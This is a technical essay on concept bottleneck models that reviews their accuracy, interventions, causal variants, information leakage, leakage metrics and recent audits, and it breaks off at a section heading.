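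Koh and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks were competitive with standard networks. That is fair for the knees, where radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. On birds, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two bottlenecks' rates were at least 6.5 points higher. The lowest bird error, 16.2%, came from a network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its answer on them. So on birds, the concept labels seem to have improved accuracy, while the bottleneck seems to have reduced it. In 2026, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* still listed lost accuracy among the field's open problems, and compared bottlenecks with plain linear classifiers on the same image encoder.

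Bottlenecks can also learn from less data. On the knees, a sequential bottleneck with about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the number of examples grows without limit. There, the bottleneck's excess error (the part that better fitting could remove) divided by the standard model's is at most

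((*k*/*d*)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where *d* is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and answers nine times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.11. A bottleneck therefore helps most when a few cleanly labelled concepts stand between a large input and a noisy answer.

The experimenters tested interventions by using the recorded concept labels in place of an expert's corrections. Correcting just two knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird accuracy also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts (all the wing colours form one group, for instance). The program chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Independent bottlenecks gained the most when the experimenters replaced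 many values, as one would expect, because their heads had learned from true labels. A joint knee model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received true values, because its concept scores differed too much from the labels.

These gains are probably larger than a real expert would achieve. The bird labels were assigned by species, so if annotators saw black wings in most pictures of crows, every crow was labelled black-winged. A correction could supply information about the species that a birdwatcher looking at one photo might not have. Koh and colleagues therefore call the bird results optimistic, and they limited the corrections to parts visible in the photo. The knee labels have a milder version of the problem, because radiologists had not assessed eight of the ten features in patients who never reached a certain grade, and the dataset records those features as absent.

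The species-wide labels also make the 3% concept error hard to interpret. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that these labels match the annotations of individual photos only about 82% of the time. An encoder that reported only what each photo showed would therefore disagree with the labels far more than 3% of the time. To reach 3% error, an encoder has to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photo.

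### Which parts can people see?

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), describes models with a built-in concept layer as inherently transparent, "at least to some extent". The three parts of such a model differ greatly in how transparent they are.

**The head.** A linear head is about as transparent as a model can be. Anyone with the file can read its weights and, with only three concepts, redo the calculation. The bird model's head is much bigger, with 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in all. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that developers typically use either a linear layer or a neural network for the head. The knee model's head is a neural network with 3,151 parameters, more than twice as many as the largest of the tiny networks in *AlgZoo*.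 Its inputs have clear names, which helps, but no single weight gives the effect of a bone spur. When Koh and colleagues replaced this head with a linear one, accuracy before correction was similar but interventions became less effective, and they could not explain why.

Naming the values in the concept layer makes the model more decomposable, in Lipton's sense, and lets a birdwatcher compare "striped chest: 0.2" with the photo. But the value doesn't show how the encoder reached it. The audit tested encoders that computed each concept score from a small patch of the photo, so the evidence could be traced. When trained on species-wide labels, these encoders often scored concepts about the body, wing and tail using the bird's head. The audit also covered up bird parts in photos given to a concept embedding model, a variant that passes a longer list of numbers to the model's head for each concept.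 Covering the relevant part barely changed the concept scores.

The encoder in the bird model is the same Inception network as before, with more than 20 million parameters. Anyone can inspect these, as with any published network, but they are just as hard to survey. The head that people can follow holds roughly a thousandth of the model's parameters. Another of Koh's experiments suggests how an image's background can affect the encoder. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottlenecks about 48% to 50%. The bottlenecks did better because each concept had appeared with many species and so against many backgrounds. A user could not tell from a list of concept values that the background had influenced them.

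Interpretability also depends on what the user can see. A user who can see the concept values and the weights can predict the answer exactly, but one who has only the photo must first guess the concept values and may get them wrong. For example, a birdwatcher who sees a striped chest would expect "Savannah sparrow", but the model gives the opposite answer because its value for that concept is 0.2. User studies are needed to find out whether seeing the concepts helps people understand the model or make better decisions.

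The encoder can be transparent when the inputs have plain meanings. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, object that other concept-based models define their concepts by black-box classifiers, so a user cannot check whether "anxiety" in the model means what a doctor means. They worked with medical records made up of counts of diagnosis and drug codes. In their model, a patient has a concept if at least one code on that concept's list appears in the record. A user starts each list with one code, such as "generalized anxiety". The program then proposes other codes that would improve prediction, and the user accepts or rejects them. A clinician would probably accept the drug lorazepam for "anxiety" but reject "other insomnia", even if including it made the model more accurate.

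Both the lists and the logistic regression on top are readable, so the whole model is transparent. However, the experiments used simulated users, and the method depends on inputs that a person can judge one by one. Image pixels don't meet this requirement, because no one could say whether a particular pixel belongs to "striped chest".

### Six, a hundred or a thousand concepts

Six yes-or-no concepts have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. A developer could print the head's output for each combination on a single page, and a user could check all six concepts against a photo in a few seconds.

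With 100 concepts there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so no one can list the model's answer to each. A person with a calculator can still check a single prediction, but would more likely look only at the largest contributions, which can mislead. If the ten largest add up to +2.0 and the other ninety average −0.03 each, the ninety contribute −2.7 and the total is −0.7, so someone who read only the top ten would predict the wrong answer. Correcting 100 values one at a time is also slow, which is one reason to let users set a whole group at once by answering a single question such as "what colour is the wing?"

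Many recent bottlenecks avoid human labelling by using large, automatically generated concept vocabularies. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnyBottle* that vocabularies of thousands of concepts lead to duplicates and split single concepts into several, which makes models harder to debug and correct. In the sparrow example, suppose the weight of 3 on "striped chest" is divided equally among "striped chest", "streaked breast" and "dark lines on breast", each with a value of 0.2. The prediction stays the same, but if the birdwatcher corrects only the first concept, the score rises to 0.2 instead of 1.8, and the probability to 0.55 instead of 0.86.

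*AnyBottle* starts with a large pool of candidate concepts and an opaque reference classifier. In each round, the program finds the examples on which the outputs of the bottleneck and the reference differ most, looks for parts of the input that only the reference uses, and adds the candidate that best accounts for the remaining difference. It stops when new concepts no longer help. The method then trains the final head to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so that easy inputs use only a few. In tests on eight image and text datasets, it needed about a tenth as many concepts as comparable bottlenecks, and its accuracy stayed close to the reference's. The concepts are named last, and Stammer and colleagues want a person to check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands.

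The head can use only what the concepts express, so cutting too many of them lowers accuracy. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues tested this in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) on Asia, a synthetic dataset about lung disease. The task was to predict breathlessness. A linear bottleneck with all the concepts reached 71% accuracy, the same as an opaque network. When smoking was the only concept left, accuracy fell to 56%.

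As the number of concepts grows, every weight in a linear head remains readable, but the head as a whole becomes harder for a person to follow, and being able to read the weights loses much of its practical value. The number of concepts does not affect how far people can see into the encoder.

### Semantic and causal opacity

De Felice and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's complexity can make it opaque. A model is *semantically opaque* to a user if its decisions rest on features that mean nothing to that user, like the unnamed *z*₁₇ in the embedding formula. It is *causally opaque* if the user can't understand how its variables depend on one another in producing a decision. One way to check for causal opacity is to ask what-if questions, such as what the model would predict if a certain variable had a different value.

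An ordinary bottleneck mainly addresses semantic opacity. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, argue that it does little about the causal kind because it rests on two unrealistic assumptions: that the concepts are independent of one another, and that each acts directly on the answer. In symbols, the encoder treats the probability of a set of concept values as a simple product,

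*p*(*c*₁, ..., *c*ₖ | *x*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) × ... × *p*(*c*ₖ | *x*).

Suppose a model sets insurance premiums from "smoker" and several health conditions. If a clerk changes "smoker" from no to yes, the premium changes by the weight on smoking, but the model's estimate of the customer's health stays the same.

Several later designs let a correction to one concept spread to others. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) arranges the concepts in a graph, so that correcting one can change those below it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models that hold the corrected values constant and sample the remaining concepts again, given the input and the corrections. This can save the user work, but one correction may also change values the user never touched.

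Whether an ordinary bottleneck is causally *opaque* is debatable. From the concept layer onwards, its structure is simple and fully known, since the only arrows run from each concept to the answer. De Felice and colleagues describe such a bottleneck as causally transparent. Users can't see how the concept values become related inside the encoder, where "smoker" and "bronchitis" may depend on the same features of an X-ray. Dominici and colleagues' claim that the structure is too crude is stronger than their suggestion that it is hidden.

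A third question is whether the model's structure matches the world's. De Felice and colleagues call a model *causally reliable* if it does. Their example is a bottleneck that classifies a coloured digit as odd or even from two concepts, "number" and "colour". The model is causally transparent because its structure is visible, with one arrow from each concept to the answer. But it isn't causally reliable, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. Dominici and colleagues describe a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and predicts heart attacks from smoking. It might predict well, even though smoking causes the cancer and not the reverse.

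Koh and colleagues stress that their interventions change a value in the model, not the thing it stands for. This distinction matters when someone wants to act on an explanation. Suppose swelling goes along with arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still make the predicted grade more accurate, because swelling is evidence of arthritis, but that doesn't mean reducing the swelling would treat the disease.

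### A bottleneck with a causal graph

De Felice and colleagues designed their model to address causal opacity and causal reliability together. It replaces the flat concept layer with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the Asia data, arrows lead from smoking to bronchitis and to lung cancer, and from these towards breathlessness. The model runs in three steps:

1. A neural encoder turns the input into a separate list of unnamed numbers for each concept.
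2. Concepts with no causes in the graph, such as "smoker", get their values directly from these numbers.
3. Every other concept gets its value from a weighted sum of its direct causes.

For breathlessness, the last step is

*p*(breathless) = σ(θ₁·*p*(bronchitis) + θ₂·*p*(tuberculosis or cancer)),

where σ converts the sum to a probability. A correction to "smoker" now flows through bronchitis and cancer to the final answer. The user can see the path it takes.

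Experts can supply the graph, or a program can build it. De Felice and colleagues first ran a standard search algorithm that proposes arrows from patterns in the data. Data alone often can't settle which way an arrow points, so a language model then used retrieved documents to decide the doubtful cases. On the Asia data, the finished graph had one wrong arrow, compared with 11 for a flat bottleneck. On data about proteins in human cells, the language model reduced the wrong arrows from 17 to 7. The protein result is weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a new field, where no document would contain the answer, because the documents for this test apparently included the original study of those proteins.

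In most of the tests the model was about as accurate as the alternatives, but the graph clearly helped when experimenters corrected the concepts. In one experiment, all odd digits were green in the training data, while all even digits were green in the test data. Every model failed at first, including the new causal one, because the encoders had learned to link digits with colour. When the experimenters supplied the true digit, the causal model classified about 90% of cases correctly, far more than the others. The program had removed the arrow from colour, so the answer depended only on the digit.

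Another experiment used photos of faces and an imaginary hiring manager who favours attractive applicants. In the graph, attractiveness affects hiring only through a variable called "qualified". When the experimenters fixed that variable, the effect of "attractive" on the decision fell to exactly zero, because fixing it blocks the only path. In a linear bottleneck, the effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%. The zero applies only to the value of the concept "attractive". The weights in the final sum still come from the photo, so an applicant's looks could affect the decision through them.

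This is possible because a second neural network, called a *hypernetwork*, sets the weights θ₁ and θ₂ afresh for each input. A user can read the weights for one patient but can't see why they have those values, or assume that they will be similar for the next patient. In one worked case from the Asia data, the model predicted no breathlessness because "tuberculosis or cancer" had a large negative weight. Read literally, this means that a serious lung disease made breathlessness less likely. The arrow between the two is medically correct, but the weight should be positive. De Felice and colleagues say they don't claim to recover the true equations.

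They also prove that the model can approximate any relationship between input and answer, whatever the graph looks like. They present this as a strength, and it explains how the model kept 71% accuracy on the Asia data when smoking was the only concept left, while the ordinary bottleneck fell to 56%. But the extra information reaches the answer through the encoder's unnamed numbers rather than through "smoker", and the graph doesn't explain those numbers.

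## Do the named concepts carry only what their names say?

A concept's value is a number, and the task head can respond to any difference in that number, including differences that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a bottleneck identifies Savannah sparrows from a single concept, "striped chest", and two photos score 0.6 and 0.9 on it. (The numbers are invented.) Both values are above one half, so both chests count as striped. The head computes

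score = 20 × (*c* − 0.75),

which gives −3 for the first photo and +3 for the second, or probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The model gives opposite answers for two birds that it describes in the same way. Rounding both values to 1 before the head receives them makes both scores +5, and the difference disappears.

Some of the difference might be legitimate, since 0.6 could mean that a branch hides half the chest. But training can also create such a difference just because it improves the answers. Suppose half the striped birds are Savannah sparrows, half belong to another striped species, and no concept separates the two. If the encoder gives every striped chest 0.9, the head can do no better than chance, and its average task loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the encoder gives the other species 0.6 instead, the task loss falls to 0.05, while the average concept loss rises by only 0.20. Joint training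 with λ = 1 therefore favors the leak, because it lowers the total loss. With λ above about 3.2, this leak would raise the total loss, but a steeper head could get the same answers from a smaller difference. For example, 600 × (*c* − 0.895) turns 0.89 and 0.90 into −3 and +3. Concept accuracy is 100% in all of these cases.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the unrounded values *ĉ* give about the answer *y* beyond what the rounded values *c* already give:

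*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*).

Here *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows only that the chest is striped has one bit of uncertainty about which of the two species the animal is. Someone who also knows the exact value has none, so the value leaks one bit.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Everything in this model from the concept layer onwards is visible, and the formula is correct, because raising the value by 0.1 does add 2 to the score. Only the label is misleading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) separates these two standards: an explanation has *causal faithfulness* if it correctly states a variable's effect on the output, and *semantic faithfulness* if it correctly describes what the variable represents.

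Madsen and colleagues break causal and semantic faithfulness down into five conditions. For causal faithfulness, the variable must take part in the computation, the explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the variable, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in training. For semantic faithfulness, the description must be accurate, and the described variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported. They class leakage as a semantic failure. Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing it has exactly the predicted effect, but a reader who trusts the label won't know that gender influences the output.

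A wrong label also makes corrections unreliable. If a birdwatcher confirms that the bird in the first photo has a striped chest and sets the value to 1, the score rises from −3 to +5. The model then wrongly predicts "Savannah sparrow", although the birdwatcher was right about the chest.

### The first reports

Researchers found leakage within about a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. As *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues showed it in jointly trained bottlenecks in 2021, and Mahinpei and colleagues then showed it in sequentially trained ones. The second result is more surprising because a sequential encoder learns only from the concept labels, not the species labels. Its confidence can still vary between species, and the head can learn to use that variation. Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels the encoder responded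 to, and found that it used the whole bird to predict concepts such as leg colour.

In 2022 Havasi and colleagues proposed *hard* bottlenecks, which round each concept to yes or no before the head receives it, whereas *soft* bottlenecks pass on the unrounded values. They also added a side channel that carries extra information from the encoder to the head. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel can make a hard bottleneck more accurate but makes it less interpretable and less responsive to corrections.

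The same paper reports that even hard concepts can leak if the model includes irrelevant ones. For example, eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible combinations of values, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, whatever the concepts are named.

### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards an encoder for producing a value from which the concept can be read, which makes the value *sufficient* for the concept. The loss doesn't require the value to be *minimal*, meaning that it contains no other information. In the worst case, a value could encode the entire photo and still satisfy the objective.

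Their remedy is a penalty on

*I*(*Z*_j; *X* | *C*_j),

the information that value *Z*_j gives about the input *X* when the concept *C*_j is already known. The penalty is zero only if two photos that agree on the concept always have the same distribution of values. It can't be calculated directly, so Almudévar and colleagues add a small component that predicts the value from the concept label alone, and penalise the distance between this prediction and the encoder's output. Put as a quantity to minimise, the full training loss is

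*L*_Y + β·*L*_C + γ·Σ_j *D*_KL(*p*(*z*_j | *x*) ‖ *q*(*z*_j | *c*_j)),

where *D*_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first two terms are those of an ordinary joint bottleneck, and γ sets the strength of the new one.

For a yes-or-no concept, the model draws the value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the encoder's output. The penalty pulls the centre towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, in proportion to the squared distance. The random noise hides small differences. A steep head could exploit the gap between 2.9 and 3.1 if the values were exact, but the two bell curves overlap almost completely. Interventions are also more straightforward, because a minimal bottleneck is trained to use a value near +3 for "present", whereas Koh and colleagues had to choose one after training.

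Almudévar and colleagues tested for leakage by leaving some known attributes out of the concept set and training a separate network to predict them from the concept values. They measured how much these values reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures whose attributes, such as object shape and colour, are known exactly. CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2 contain ordinary photos of objects, birds and other animals.

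| Dataset | Omitted information, ordinary bottleneck | Omitted information, minimal bottleneck (high γ) | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal (high γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all the omitted information that the test could detect, and accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the drop as a defect, because the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from something other than its concepts. The penalty removed much less on photos, and they acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on such varied data. Ordinary bottlenecks also kept information of no use for the task. On Shapes3D, their values reduced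 uncertainty about orientation, an irrelevant attribute, by 20.6%. Minimal bottlenecks didn't reduce it at any setting of γ.

The test can miss leakage of the answer itself. With a low γ, the minimal bottleneck on Shapes3D held only 2.5% of the omitted information but still identified every shape. Models that pass on only yes-or-no values scored about 30% on the same task, which is probably near the limit of what the concepts support. The low-γ model's values must therefore have carried information about the shape, despite carrying little about the floor and wall colours that the test measured.

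Minimal bottlenecks also responded better to corrections. In ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Minimal ones with a low or medium γ improved the most on CIFAR-10 and CUB, especially when the experimenters corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, all designs responded about equally well.

### Two leakage scores

A developer who wants to compare models needs a number for leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two. The *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted value reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

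CTL_i = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*_i, *y*) − *I*(*c*_i, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *c*_i is now the human label and *ĉ*_i the model's value. The score for the model is the average over its concepts. Among the striped birds of the opening example, "striped" says nothing about the species and the value settles it, so the score is 1, the maximum. The *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It is above zero if the value for "striped chest", say, reveals more about "white throat" than the true label for "striped chest" does.

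Models with similar test accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft bottlenecks on Shapes3D images, and both got essentially every concept and every answer right. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model was as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The less accurate model had been trained with a λ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which put less weight on the concepts. It was also the leakier model by both leakage scores.

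Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. ICL was usually a somewhat weaker predictor. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had a correlation of 0.44 on CUB, compared with 0.72 for CTL, and no correlation on a set of skin-lesion images. CTL's correlation on those images was 0.49, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so CTL is more useful for flagging a possible loss of accuracy than for predicting its size.

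Parisini and colleagues list four main causes of leakage: too little weight on the concept loss, concept values that can hold more information than the labels need, an incomplete set of concepts, and a head of the wrong form. Raising that weight, λ, reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and above roughly 10 the model often failed to learn the task properly. They illustrate incompleteness with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts describing local tissue don't capture, so the model may encode that information in a concept such as tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also changes the model's information about the spread.

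### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept more room on purpose. For every concept the encoder computes a probability *ĉ* and two lists of numbers, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent". The head receives the mixture

*ĉ*·*v*⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*)·*v*⁻.

Correcting the concept to "present" sets *ĉ* to 1, so the head receives only *v*⁺. During training, the program makes such corrections at random, and the model learns to respond to them. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks.

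But the encoder computes *v*⁺ from the photo, so two striped birds can have completely different lists for "striped chest". A correction selects a list but doesn't remove any information from it. Parisini and colleagues therefore warn that good results after corrections don't show that a concept embedding model is free of leakage, and that the leakier of two models may even respond better to corrections.

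They found that these models leak information about the answer, as their design intends, and also about other concepts. The random corrections during training cause a further type, which they call *alignment leakage*. They reject the claim that concept embeddings resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability, and say the design favours accuracy.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for several designs, using one training run of each. CTL was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Extra information in the concepts can't improve such a model's predictions, so a low score is reassuring only if the concepts determine the answer.

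### Where the accuracy comes from

Several studies from 2026 tested properties of concept models that accuracy figures don't measure. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* first measured how well the concepts alone can identify a bird. Classifiers given the human annotations of each photo named the right species at most 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottlenecks exceed 70%. The gap is too large to ignore, but the audit treats 37% as a rough reference level rather than a ceiling, because each photo's annotations came from one crowd worker and contain many mistakes, and because a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label can't express.

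The experimenters then tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores that the model displays. For a jointly trained ordinary bottleneck, the classifier reached 69.0%, compared with 72.6% for the model itself. The gap was larger for concept embedding models, especially those trained on annotations of individual photos. In that case the model reached 67.5%, while the classifier reached only 52.2% from the displayed scores and 68.6% from the model's hidden lists. Roughly 15 points of the model's accuracy therefore depended on information that the scores don't show to users.

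Rounding the ordinary bottleneck's 112 scores to yes or no hardly helped. With the usual species-wide labels, the rounded scores still gave 68.5%. Rounding fixed the opening example because all the extra information was in the fractions, but here it is in the pattern of yeses and noes. An encoder that has recognised the species can report that species' usual attributes. CTL would probably miss most of this information, because it compares each value with its label, and the labels themselves already depend on the species.

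To find where the information came from, the experimenters restricted how much of the photo each score could draw on.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photo | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Concept accuracy also fell, so poorer concept recognition explains some of the drop in species accuracy, and the networks may have differed in other ways too. But with 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy fell by about 5 points while species accuracy fell by 29, to near the reference level. Joint training on those patches raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%, as one would expect if the task loss reshapes the scores to suit the answer.

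Blurring the relevant body part lowered a concept embedding model's concept scores by only 0.034 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The predictions therefore depended on evidence that the concept scores barely reflected.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs on three image datasets. The clearest case is PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts reached only 12% class accuracy. The three hard designs scored 9% or 10%, as expected, but the three soft ones scored between 71% and 75%. All six recognised the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy. Most of the soft designs' class accuracy on this dataset therefore can't have come from the concepts as people had labelled them. CTL also showed almost no leakage in the hard designs and more in the soft ones.

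The minimal bottleneck, one of the soft designs, scored 72%, so the penalty Alshami and colleagues used, whatever its strength, can't have closed the leak on this dataset. Their minimal bottleneck also recognised only 72% of the concepts on CUB, compared with about 96% in Almudévar and colleagues' own tests. The method seems to depend heavily on its settings.

*CBM-Bench* also tested whether concept values depend on the right part of the image. One test gave the models images of artificial birds with one attribute swapped for another. They detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which was below chance, so they had probably memorised which attributes go together. Another test measured how much of the evidence for a concept lay inside its labelled region. For the ordinary bottleneck on CUB, the share was 28% with one standard method of tracing evidence and 65% with another,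 so the absolute figures mean little. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are small, every method gave 10% or less for every design.

Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, poor localisation and overlap between concepts into an "intervention risk" score, on which hard designs generally do better. They call the score a heuristic, and it doesn't measure what happens when someone corrects a concept.

Another test for leakage is to make the concept labels meaningless by shuffling them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that hard bottlenecks trained on shuffled labels fell to about chance accuracy, as they should if their predictions depend on what the concepts mean. A "label-free" bottleneck, which scores concepts with a general image-and-text model instead of human labels, stayed almost as accurate as before. Its head could evidently identify the classes from the exact concept scores,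 regardless of the concepts' names.

Concept values can also stop matching their names when photo quality drops. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three bottlenecks that take their input from CLIP, an image-and-text network, on clean photos and on versions with ten kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and dead pixels. At the highest severity, CLIP's summary of the image still pointed in a broadly similar direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72, where 1 means the same direction. But the top-ranked concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet photos and 89–100% of CUB photos, and average accuracy on CUB fell from 75–78% to 16–29%.

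The reordering was most extreme in a model with 2,048 concepts whose values always sum to 1, so each value is tiny. In a photo of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's value from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The head scales each value by its usual spread, about 0.00003 for this concept, so the small change became a drop from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the prediction changed to "American egret". A monitor that tracked only the overall size of the values would not have detected this change.

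Zhang and colleagues then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the head. On moderately damaged photos, this raised accuracy by about one point on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, depending on the model. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped. The study measured stability, not leakage, and tested only synthetic damage and one image encoder. Some change in the ranking is also reasonable when a photo is barely recognisable. But the model still presents its list of concepts as the reason for its answer, with no sign of a problem.

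### The case for leakage

If the concepts don't determine the answer, a model without leakage can't be accurate. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that outside benchmarks the concepts usually don't determine the answer, because labels are expensive and no one can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either use unnamed information or make mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that users won't accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, and concludes that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

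Leakage is *benign*, on this account, if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the unnamed part of the model's representation, the residual *R*, holds everything the input says about the answer that the concepts leave out:

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

*Localisation* means that a concept's contribution to the answer is in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. The correction then does not change the residual.

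Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a term to the training loss, *L*_int, which is the error the model makes after someone has corrected every concept. The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model, which passed 500 unnamed values to its head alongside the 22 named ones, reached 73.3% accuracy with this term, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid gained more from corrections. The term also made an ordinary network, trained without a concept loss, respond to corrections through 22 of its internal values.

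Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used the concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in the hybrid and the independent bottleneck. The overlap was 4.5 between two training runs of the independent bottleneck, and only 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the extra term. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the independent bottleneck interpretable wouldn't also call the hybrid interpretable. The claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable can't be tested until someone defines "interpretable".

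When interpretability is defined as a person's ability to predict or explain the output, the claim can be tested, but comparing the weights doesn't settle it. Someone who knows the 22 concept values that the independent bottleneck passes to its head can work out its prediction exactly. For the hybrid, they would also need the 500 unnamed values, and many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That seems to confuse the model's prediction with the bird's true species. The concepts can't fully explain the species, but they do fully explain such a model's prediction, even when it is wrong.

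The point about usefulness is stronger. A partial explanation of a model that is right 73% of the time may well be more useful to a birdwatcher than a complete explanation of one that is right less than half the time. The audit's team takes a similar view, and asks only that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### When partial corrections do harm

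In practice, an expert would correct only a few concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benign leakage makes this safe. The team includes people from both sides of the dispute, among them Espinosa Zarlenga and Banerji, a co-author of Parisini's paper.

They proved that replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones can increase its expected error by an arbitrarily large amount, even if the model meets the localisation condition exactly and the sufficiency condition as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections by themselves, because the result also depends on the head.

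Suppose a model grades a knee by adding 2 × "bone spurs" to an unnamed residual, and the true grade is 2. The encoder gives bone spurs a value of 0.5 when the true value is 1, and the residual adds 1.0 to make up the difference, so the grade is correct. If a radiologist then corrects bone spurs to 1, the residual stays at 1.0 and the grade rises to 3, because the head had learned to rely on the encoder's mistake and the residual's compensation occurring together.

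Verghese and colleagues measured how often correcting concepts makes a model worse on CUB. They built 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With *L*_int, the average model was slightly better after all 50 corrections. But in 91.2% of the orders, the expected loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the answer.

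Their remedy is a further term, *L*_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss:

*L*_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

The program samples different stages of the process at random during training. With both terms, 51.4% of the orders still contained a harmful point, but the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. Most of the remaining harm is therefore very small. But a user cannot tell which corrections will cause it, and random orders may not resemble the ones an expert would choose.

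### What would count as a failure?

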